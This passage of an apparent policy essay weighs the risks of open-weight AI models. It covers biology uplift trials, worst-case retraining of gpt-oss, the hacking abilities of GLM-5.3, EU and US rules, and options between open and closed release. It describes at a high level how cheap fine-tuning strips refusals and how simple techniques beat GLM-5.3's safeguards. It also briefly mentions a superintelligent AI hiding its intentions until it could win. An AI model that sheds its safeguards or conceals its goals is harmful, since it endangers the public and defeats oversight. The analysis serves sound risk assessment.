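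Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They followed the same steps for sexual images of real people made without their consent and reached the opposite conclusion, because open image models let non-experts produce pictures of a specific person, defences were weak, and there were already many victims. The framework therefore doesn't automatically favour openness, even though the paper's 25 authors include employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which had reasons to defend openness.

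Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six hadn't demonstrated an added risk, but there may still be one, which matters a great deal when nobody can undo a release. They acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen threats.

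Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose 2% of would-be attackers succeed with a search engine, 5% with a closed model whose safeguards they have to evade, 6% with the best existing open model, and 7% with a new open model. The new model adds five percentage points over the search engine, two over the closed model, and one over the existing open model.

A developer deciding about a single release can reasonably use the smallest figure, because the other open model is already available. But suppose five developers release models in turn, and each adds one percentage point to the success rate and calls the increase negligible. Together they raise the rate from 6% to 11%, even though no single decision looked dangerous.

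### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers can measure marginal risk directly by giving some people a model and comparing them with people who have only the existing alternative. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use for gene therapy.

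The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, including YouTube and Wikipedia, but no language models. The other 77 had the same resources and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received any teaching beyond safety and an introduction to language models. The people judging the results didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

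Of the participants with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) of those with only the internet. So few people succeeded that chance could easily explain the difference of 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with models cutting success from 6.6% to under 2% or raising it to about 17%.

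Other results slightly favoured the group with models. They succeeded more often at growing cells, the core task with the highest success rate (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the others), and finished it about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison. Participants with models also got further through the work at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

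The models' mistakes help explain the small effect. The models gave useful instructions for routine procedures but often named the wrong genetic sequences and materials for a harder task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with access to models came to think the models helped them less, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

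The trial used closed models with their classifiers switched off, which made them roughly comparable to open-weight models of the same ability without such filters. The results are therefore somewhat reassuring about what novices could have done with open models that good. But the trial's models date from mid-2025, and the best open-weight models now trail closed ones by well under a year, so they have almost certainly overtaken those in the trial. The results are also weak evidence about trained biologists, who could recognise a wrong sequence and correct it.

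### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

A randomized trial takes months, and developers usually want an answer before they release a model. OpenAI tried a faster approach with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers had usually estimated harm by testing how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Such tests reveal little about a version that someone has retrained.

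The team therefore tried to make the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and at least $1 million for computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they produced versions that hardly ever refused and were especially capable in biology or hacking. OpenAI has not released these versions. The team compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model, with its refusals removed, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

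The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and worse than o3 at hacking.

OpenAI labels a model "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, for example by giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety group concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach that level in biology or hacking. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. These findings contributed to the decision to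 release gpt-oss.

OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to release the model, and it ran most of the tests and set the threshold itself. But its comparison with rival open models was stricter than it had to be. The team retrained gpt-oss for harm and tested the rivals unmodified, which probably overstates what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues also published the unflattering evidence that OpenAI's data filtering had achieved little. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training by about half, yet the model did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the cut.

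Most of the tests are questions and computer exercises. The laboratory trial suggests that success on those doesn't easily translate into success in the lab, so the study may overstate the practical danger in biology. But it estimated the worst that attackers could do with the training methods of 2025. People can apply better methods to the same weights later, and OpenAI can't prevent it.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

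Evidence from 2026 is less reassuring, especially about hacking. The AI safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays the results from TechCrunch. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

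Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A model that is a few months behind but refuses nothing may be more useful to a criminal than a better model that refuses. SaferAI doesn't sell a rival model, but as an AI safety organisation it has some interest in finding dangers. Its count of refusals also measures whether a model will help, not how much that help adds to what a user could already do.

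In their tests, AISI and CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models at hacking, which supports the finding on ability. Z.ai had published no results on hacking benchmarks. CAISI completed its assessment on July 8, three weeks after the weights became public and too late to influence the release.

The most alarming study is *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in September. It compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier, describing it as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to do something the owner doesn't want, such as reading private files.

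*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the main results. On ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to rank the two models. On 100 tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws in a browser engine, device drivers and network equipment. All the tests ran on isolated systems.

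In the cheapest demonstration, GLM-5.3 Flash used public information about two known flaws to combine them into a working exploit. The model worked for eight hours, which cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, and needed 20 minutes of a person's attention.

Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A version of GLM-5.3 whose refusals they had weakened kept most of its normal abilities. They conclude that the lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, but they acknowledge that defenders can also benefit from the model.

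Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so a finding that open weights are dangerous and Claude is well protected suits its business. The comparison of safeguards deserves the most caution, because Anthropic tested its own product with techniques it chose. The claims about ability have more support, because Z.ai also reported high scores. According to Axios, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, and this was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ahmed (2026) covered the findings in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, a headline that is easy to misread. The tests show that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one benchmark, not that it equals the newer Mythos 5.

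These results change the conclusion about automated hacking that Kapoor and colleagues reached in 2024. They had no evidence that open models helped attackers find flaws, but GLM-5.3 can find new flaws and exploit them. Its release also differs from that of gpt-oss, because GLM-5.3 succeeded at tasks on which the previous GLM failed completely. The added ability may be smaller than this comparison suggests, because Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 between the two GLM releases and CAISI found it better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Anthropic's tests show only what the model can do in a laboratory. Nobody has published a trial like Hong and colleagues' that compares real attackers, or even students, with and without an open model.

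### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The companies behind the July open letter argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Amodei replied in a statement a few days later that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thought that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because the criminals who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

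Amodei worried mainly that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. He thought this danger was the same whether or not they published the weights. But he also wrote that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, and he thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions.

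Tests can settle only part of this, because they can show whether a model can help someone make a virus but not how quickly a country could produce a vaccine. Requiring tests is also in some tension with opposing a ban. If a model proves dangerous and no safeguard would keep working after its release, a meaningful testing rule would have to block that release. For very capable models, the practical result could be close to a ban, even though Amodei opposes banning open-weight models as a category.

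Amodei gives biology as an example of an imbalance between attack and defence. He argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as the American programme to develop Covid vaccines showed. Giving everyone the same model doesn't help much if defenders lack factories and time rather than advice. The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that an attack would be quick, since about 95% of the novices with models had not succeeded after eight weeks. But they used the models of mid-2025, and Amodei is describing future ones.

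Defenders have better prospects against hacking, because a company can fix its software and distribute the update. An open model lets any organisation search its own programs for flaws before an attacker does, but someone still has to write the fix and users have to install it. The $20.40 exploit started from flaws that were already public, so attackers may be able to use cheap models against people who are slow to update. Being able to download GLM-5.3 makes a small hospital safer only if someone there has the time and skill to use it.

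The best evidence for the defenders' side is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, which it had to carry out with open-weight models after closed ones blocked its questions. Analyzing an attack's code to work out what it does closely resembles preparing an attack, so a filter can easily confuse the two. The open models helped Hugging Face understand the break-in, which was carried out by agents running on a closed developer's models.

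One investigation can't show that defenders gain more in general, and Hugging Face has a strong commercial interest in open models. Closed developers could also solve the problem by exempting trusted defenders from their filters. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But a company has to be approved before an attack, because it can't wait for approval while intruders are on its servers.

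In 2024, the low estimate of marginal risk rested partly on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers. Project Glasswing supports this assumption for organisations that a closed developer trusts. For everyone else, the Hugging Face case shows that it can fail, and that open models may be the best tools defenders can use. Restricting the release of open models would therefore hurt some defenders as well as attackers.

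### If closed models stay months ahead

Even a dangerous open model may do limited harm if a better, well-behaved closed model already exists. Scott Alexander develops this argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He describes himself as neutral about open weights and distinguishes the danger that AI systems turn against people from the danger that people misuse them.

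On the first danger, Alexander points out that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so the large companies don't yet have a solution that hobbyists with open weights could ruin. If the companies do find one, he expects their models to be about six months ahead of the best open model. The aligned models could warn people about the danger and help them prepare, and defenders would still have the advantage after the open model arrived.

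The argument is plausible, but it depends on closed developers solving alignment before anyone releases a dangerous model, and on their keeping their lead. Six months is at the upper end of recent lags for flagship models overall, though it matches Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking. If closed models have aims that conflict with people's, there are no trustworthy systems to give the warning. An open model with the same defect would make matters worse, since no company could switch off every copy.

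Alexander is more troubled by misuse, but he still opposes spending political effort on a ban in advance. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after the first small one, so campaigners should demand early action only when waiting for that "foreshock" would be too late. He thinks this is true of a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it could win. Misuse, however, would first appear as criminal hacking that did billions of dollars of damage, and he expects governments would then act.

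Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. The median number of deaths is zero on Wikipedia's list of such attacks by people not working for a state. Before AI makes attackers a thousand times as effective, it will make them twice as effective, and an attack that would have killed one person might kill two. He expects governments to panic and ban open weights at that point. He acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the two stages. He replies that better tools would also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking alone would probably get people's attention.

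This reply overlooks that a ban after the first disaster would stop new releases but leave criminals with every model already public. The remaining risk depends on how dangerous the best released model is when the ban takes effect. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling took four months, governments would have three years to respond. If each took one month, they would have nine months, and a law passed after a year would come too late. The argument depends on this rate, which nobody knows for biological attacks.

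A steady six-month lag between open and closed models is also more reassuring about hacking than about biological threats. Project Glasswing's partners used the months before GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in important software, which is the kind of preparation Alexander has in mind. The same number of months wouldn't be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine if Amodei is right about how long defence takes.

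If the gap closed, most of this protection would disappear. Attackers and defenders would get each new ability on the same day, so trusted organisations would have no time to repair software first. Marginal risk would also rise, because a new open model could no longer count as a less capable version of something people already had. A developer couldn't point to a stronger closed model that it had judged safe enough, as OpenAI could with gpt-oss. Defenders blocked by closed models' filters would also gain more from an open model, but they would have to act faster.

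The gap between open and closed models can close even if open developers don't improve any faster, because closed developers may delay their releases. Axios reported in August that some American laboratories were slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead. Holding back a finished model shrinks the gap between released models, but its developer can still use it to find flaws and warn people. Closed developers would have no stronger model in reserve for this if open developers actually caught up.

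## Who answers for a modified model, and what lies between open and closed

Once a model's weights are public, up to four parties influence what it does. The original developer trains and publishes it. A modifier retrains or edits the published weights. A host stores the weights for others to download, or runs the model for them on its own machines. A user asks the model for something and acts on the answer. One company can hold several of these roles, as Moonshot does by publishing Kimi's weights and selling access to the model.

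Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, describes a case from a congressional report in which Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model. Suppose that model writes insecure code for a bank. The bank's programmers see only the code. Each company knows its own training, but Moonshot didn't see Anysphere's, and Anysphere probably doesn't know everything in Moonshot's data.

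| Party | What it can know after release | What it can control after release |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | How it trained the model and how the published version behaves, but not what people do with private copies | Its own service, its later releases, and legal claims against people it can identify |
| Modifier | Its own training data and, if it runs tests, how the changed model behaves | The changed weights until it publishes them, and any service it sells |
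| Host | Which files it stores or which models it runs, and sometimes what customers ask | Access to its site or machines, and filters on its own service |
| User | What the request is for | What happens to the answer |

A rule is useful only if the party it binds can follow it. A law that made Moonshot answerable for every modified version of Kimi would require it to control copies it can't find. The only sure way to comply would be to keep the weights private, so in practice the law would ban open weights. Moonshot could reasonably answer for what it could test before release, including how easily others could remove the safeguards.

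Anysphere can test its model before selling it, and a regulator can easily find the company. A duty on those who modify models would therefore work for identifiable companies that sell products, but not for an anonymous person who removes a model's refusals on a rented chip. Hosts can answer only for the files they store and the services they run.

Careful users can also protect themselves. DoorDash told the congressional investigators that it treats everything such a model produces as untrusted, and that it checks model files against a cryptographic fingerprint. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since its publication, but not that the published model was safe.

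### EU rules for developers of open-weight models

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the developer that first offers the model in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

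Providers of open-source models are exempt from writing either kind of documentation and from appointing a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that publishing weights may reveal little about the training data, so the reason for the exemption doesn't apply to those two duties.

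To qualify, a model needs published weights and a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it without paying. A research-only licence fails this test, and so does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Developers may forbid uses that seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. Amazon's acceptable use policy for Ergo could pass or fail depending on how much it forbids.

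The exemption also does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models. Providers of these models must test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, although a provider can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model that used less.

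K2-Horizon shows the limits of a threshold based on compute. The usual estimate of training compute is six times the active parameters times the training tokens, which gives about 2.4 × 10^24 operations for the flagship, a quarter of the threshold. The Act also counts compute used to generate training data, but this would have to be about three times the training estimate for the model to reach the threshold. So the flagship, probably the strongest fully open model, may escape the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates it. By the same estimate, Ergo, with 55 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold at about 30 trillion tokens. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" and chose it partly because developers can estimate it easily.

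Some systemic-risk duties don't suit open-weight models well. A developer can test and filter before release, but afterwards it can't track incidents on other people's computers, and there is little point in protecting the weights from theft when anyone can download them.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

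The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act on August 29. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper training summaries. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients and notes that a request isn't a finding of wrongdoing. A company such as Z.ai could describe how it monitors its own service but could say almost nothing about downloaded copies.

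### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify when someone who changes a model takes over the provider's duties. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission says that this happens only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". As an indication of such a change, it uses computing:

modifier's training compute / original model's training compute > 1/3

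The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can definitively interpret the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so companies have good reason to follow them.

Suppose a model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, slightly more than the estimate for K2-Horizon, and someone fine-tunes it with 10^21 operations to remove its safety training.

10^21 / (3 × 10^24) = 1/3,000, or about 0.03%

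The threshold is 10^24 operations, a thousand times as many as this modifier used. At the speed Ai2 achieved training the Olmo 3 base model, 10^21 operations take about 1,000 chip-hours, which cost roughly $2,000. Reaching the threshold would cost about $2 million.

Many people could remove the safeguards with far less compute. The largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million training tokens. On a model with K2-Horizon's active parameters, that would take around 4 × 10^19 operations, less than a twentieth of the amount in the example. Editing the weights directly may require almost no training.

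Most honest alignment work also falls below the threshold. K2-Horizon's final supervised stage and Olmo 3 Think's post-training each used well under a third of the compute used to train their base models. An outside group could turn a published base model into a complete assistant, decide what it refuses, and still not count as its provider. A company that did a very large amount of reinforcement learning might cross the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications do so now and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

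If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead: a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The lower threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, 33 times what the modifier in the example used. An April 2025 draft had set a stricter threshold of about 3 × 10^21 for everyone, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The modifier in the example would have fallen below that threshold too.

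The Commission had good reason to make the final threshold relative, because the same fine-tuning data need more computing on a larger model, and a fixed threshold would treat people who modify large models more harshly. It also wanted to spare the many small developers who make harmless changes. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a change does. A fine-tune that improves a model's Estonian could easily use more computing than one that teaches it to help with cyberattacks.

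A modifier can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster argues that much of the danger comes from the software around a model, which lets it run code or use a computer's files. Adding such software uses no training compute, so the one-third test can't detect the change.

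Modifiers below the threshold can still have legal duties. A company that builds a model into a product may be the provider of that product under other parts of the Act, and the guidelines don't cover liability for harm, which depends on other laws. For models with systemic risk, the original developer must also assess risks before release. The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. This suggests that developers should foresee the effects of small modifications, including the removal of refusals, which is now a well-known practice.

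The clearest gap concerns open-weight models without systemic risk. Their developers have no duty under these rules to assess misuse, and a person who removes the safeguards cheaply doesn't become a provider. A test based on behaviour could close some of this gap. For example, anyone who sells or publishes a modified model might have to check whether it still refuses a standard list of dangerous requests. The check would also catch accidental damage, such as the loss of refusals after medical fine-tuning. But it would burden hobbyists, and people who meant to cause harm would ignore it.

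The rules can also put responsibility on a company that knows too little about the model. If a developer outside Europe clearly excludes the EU market, a European company that builds the model into a product for that market becomes the model's provider. A small Belgian firm could then be responsible for a model without knowing how it was trained.

### US policy from 2024 to late 2026

The NTIA's 2024 report on open weights advised the US government to monitor them instead of restricting them. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, and recommended that officials collect evidence and remain ready to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favorable to open models. It let each developer decide whether to publish weights, but told federal agencies to create a supportive environment for open models.

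Kimi K3 tested that position in July 2026. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, lists the measures short of a ban that officials were considering, including limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. The Commerce Department had also examined putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would block Americans from using their technology without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the department had not done so over the distillation complaints.

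In November, Trump administration officials discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times. Airbnb would have to say on its website that it uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. A disclosure rule could make companies more careful about their suppliers, but it would not affect criminals' use of the models.

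The congressional report that Uren describes came out a few days later. He thinks its account of the security risks is vague but praises its recommendation that the United States build up its own open-weight models. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The 60% figure doesn't include requests to models that companies run on their own machines.

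On November 24, a White House official told Reuters that administration policy "has been strong support for" open-weight models, according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*. So the general policy in late 2026 was still close to that of 2024, although the models had become much more capable. The debate had also shifted from what a model can do towards where it comes from, but a dangerous American open-weight model would cause the same problems for police and hospitals as a Chinese one.

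The government's most forceful interventions of 2026 affected closed American models. In June it forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. In July it began deciding which organisations could use the newest frontier models, according to two people quoted in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. Either way, officials can put pressure on a company that still controls its model, but they have much less leverage once a foreign company has published one.

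In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. Chips are the obvious candidate, and in mid-November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop companies from evading chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand will also need licences. The rule had not yet taken effect on November 18, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

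Chip controls may slow the training of future models, but they do little about model weights that already exist. They could also make it harder for a university in São Paulo to get the computing power to align a model in Portuguese.

A law requiring a licence to publish weights would face another obstacle in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the Constitution, but recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system anyway.

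### Forms of access between open and closed

Governments and developers have options besides publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table compares seven of them by how much alignment capability they spread and how much oversight they keep.

| Option | Alignment capability it spreads | Oversight it keeps | Who can defeat it | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences on public weights | High, because anyone can download and retrain the model | Low, mostly legal claims after the fact | Anonymous users and people beyond the reach of the courts | Law-abiding users whose purpose or size the terms exclude |
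| Hosting-site rules | High for models the site accepts | Low to moderate, through identity checks and removals | Anyone who has a copy or uses another site | Developers whose models the site rejects |
| Staged release | Low at first, high if the weights become public | High until then, very little afterwards | Anyone willing to wait, or a thief | Groups outside the first circle |
| Testing before release | High if the developer then publishes the weights | One strong check, then very little | Developers who skip the tests, and people who later find better ways to alter the model | Developers who can't pay for tests |
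| Monitored fine-tuning services | Moderate to high, within the models and methods on offer | High while the weights stay with the service | Customers who disguise their data, or rent ordinary chips instead | People or countries the operator doesn't serve |
| Researcher access to closed models | Low to moderate, and more in knowledge than in ability to train | High, because the developer can log and end access | Approved people who leak what they learn, or thieves who steal their accounts | Critics, students and others the developer doesn't trust |
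| Public compute | Moderate to high for projects that receive it | Moderate, through project reviews and usage logs | Applicants who misdescribe their work, or people who rent privately | Groups that don't win an allocation |

These ratings are judgements, because nobody has counted how many groups each option has enabled to align a model. The options can be combined, and several are weak alone.

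### Licences and hosting sites

Licences work best on companies with lawyers, such as banks, which will probably obey a clause against removing safeguards. Such a clause is unlikely to stop a criminal who has already decided to break more serious laws. A developer may also struggle to find out who broke its terms, because it gets no record when someone runs an altered model on a private machine.

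EU law makes it harder for developers to release a model under an open-source licence and still control who gets it. The Commission allows them to verify downloaders' identities for security, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. But the licence must also let downloaders share the model, so any one of them could lawfully publish it for everyone. The developer would have a record of the early downloaders but couldn't keep the model within a vetted group.

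A developer can make such a check more effective by forbidding redistribution, but it then loses the EU exemption and has to produce extra documentation. This is a small burden for a large company, though a university group might find it a good reason to avoid the restriction.

Hosting sites can act faster than courts. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that its creator had trained on posts from an abusive forum. But Hugging Face still lists thousands of models edited to remove refusals, so it evidently doesn't delete models for that change alone. Stricter rules would inconvenience casual users most, since others could switch sites or share files directly.

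Companies that run models for customers have more power, because they can filter requests as well as choose which models to offer. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers. That protects its data, and a provider could add its own safeguards. But concentrating use in a few hosts also gives them power over open-weight developers. NTIA cites a warning from civil liberties groups that nothing obliges the large cloud companies to host open models, and that they might favour their own.

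### Staged release and testing before release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as it learns about the risks. Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, did this with closed models that are strong at hacking. Z.ai gave security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. Until the weights are published, a developer that finds a problem can stop the release, retrain the model or keep it closed.

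How long a stage should last depends on what people need to do in that time. Two weeks may be enough to find some serious flaws in important software, but it is probably too short for every hospital to install the fixes. Outsiders who want to align the model can do little during a stage unless they are in the first group to get access. Governments can also influence who is in that group, as the CNBC report suggests, so staged release may concentrate power even when it is done for safety.

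Testing can give a clearer reason to widen access or stop. For an open-weight model, the tests need to cover a version deliberately retrained for harm, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. They also have to finish before the weights are published, which CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not.

Forlini (2026) reported in July, in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that the Trump administration was close to finishing a voluntary process for developers to submit advanced models before release. Anthropic wants mandatory tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

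A closed developer may pass a test by adding filters that an open one can't rely on, so it's reasonable to suspect that the test favors closed developers. But this doesn't make the test unfair, because the filters do limit what users can do. The test would be unfair if it cost so much that only large companies could afford it. Public institutes could test models for small developers, though a unit of 36 people can't examine many models thoroughly.

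Developers in another country may publish models without testing them. In Hall's article, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. The EU can order a foreign company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could keep it out of European products, but copies would still be easy to find. A testing rule would therefore need agreement between the countries that produce the strongest open-weight models, chiefly China and the United States.

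### Monitored fine-tuning services

In October 2025, the American start-up Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Customers write the training program and provide the data, and the company runs the training on its own chips, using low-rank adaptation. A group can fine-tune a model far too large for its own machines without learning to run a cluster, but it still needs good preference data and tests.

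Such a service can check customers' identities, scan the training data and test the resulting model, which a developer of published weights can't do. Scanning the data alone would miss important cases, such as the harmless medical questions that weakened a model's refusals in the *RefusalGuard* experiment. An operator that tested each finished model for refusals would catch this and could warn honest customers about damage they hadn't noticed.

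The oversight lasts only while the weights stay with the operator. Tinker lets customers download the weights they trained, combine them with the public base model and continue elsewhere. This protects customers if the service closes or raises its prices, but it also lets them avoid its monitoring. An operator that forbade downloads would keep more control, but its customers would be as dependent on it as OpenAI's fine-tuning customers are on OpenAI. Someone with bad intentions can bypass all such services, because the same open weights run on any rented chips.

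Monitoring is harder to evade with closed models because customers have no public copy to use instead. Under the Commission's guidelines, when someone fine-tunes a model through a developer's interface, control over the weights may help determine whether the user or the developer counts as having modified it. A developer that keeps the weights may therefore also keep legal responsibility for the modified model, which seems right because it can still test the model and switch it off.

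### Researcher access and public compute

Access to closed models can let outsiders check a company's claims without giving everyone the weights. It ranges from an account with fewer filters to permission to fine-tune the model or study its internal activity. An account is enough to look for behaviour the company missed, but learning how to align a frontier model requires the ability to change the model and compare the results.

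Companies now choose most of the people who get such access. According to Hall, Foerster says that some providers help researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get help. The distinction is understandable, but defenders need to know which attacks work. A company also has little reason to admit researchers who are likely to embarrass it. An independent body could decide who gets access, and the company could object if it gave its reasons.

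European public institutions use both routes. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which relays a Politico story, reports that the EU's Joint Research Centre is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure machines and didn't have to negotiate special access with the developers. The EU's cybersecurity agency also tests several Chinese models, but for leading closed models it relies on access from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those companies or a US government order could end that access.

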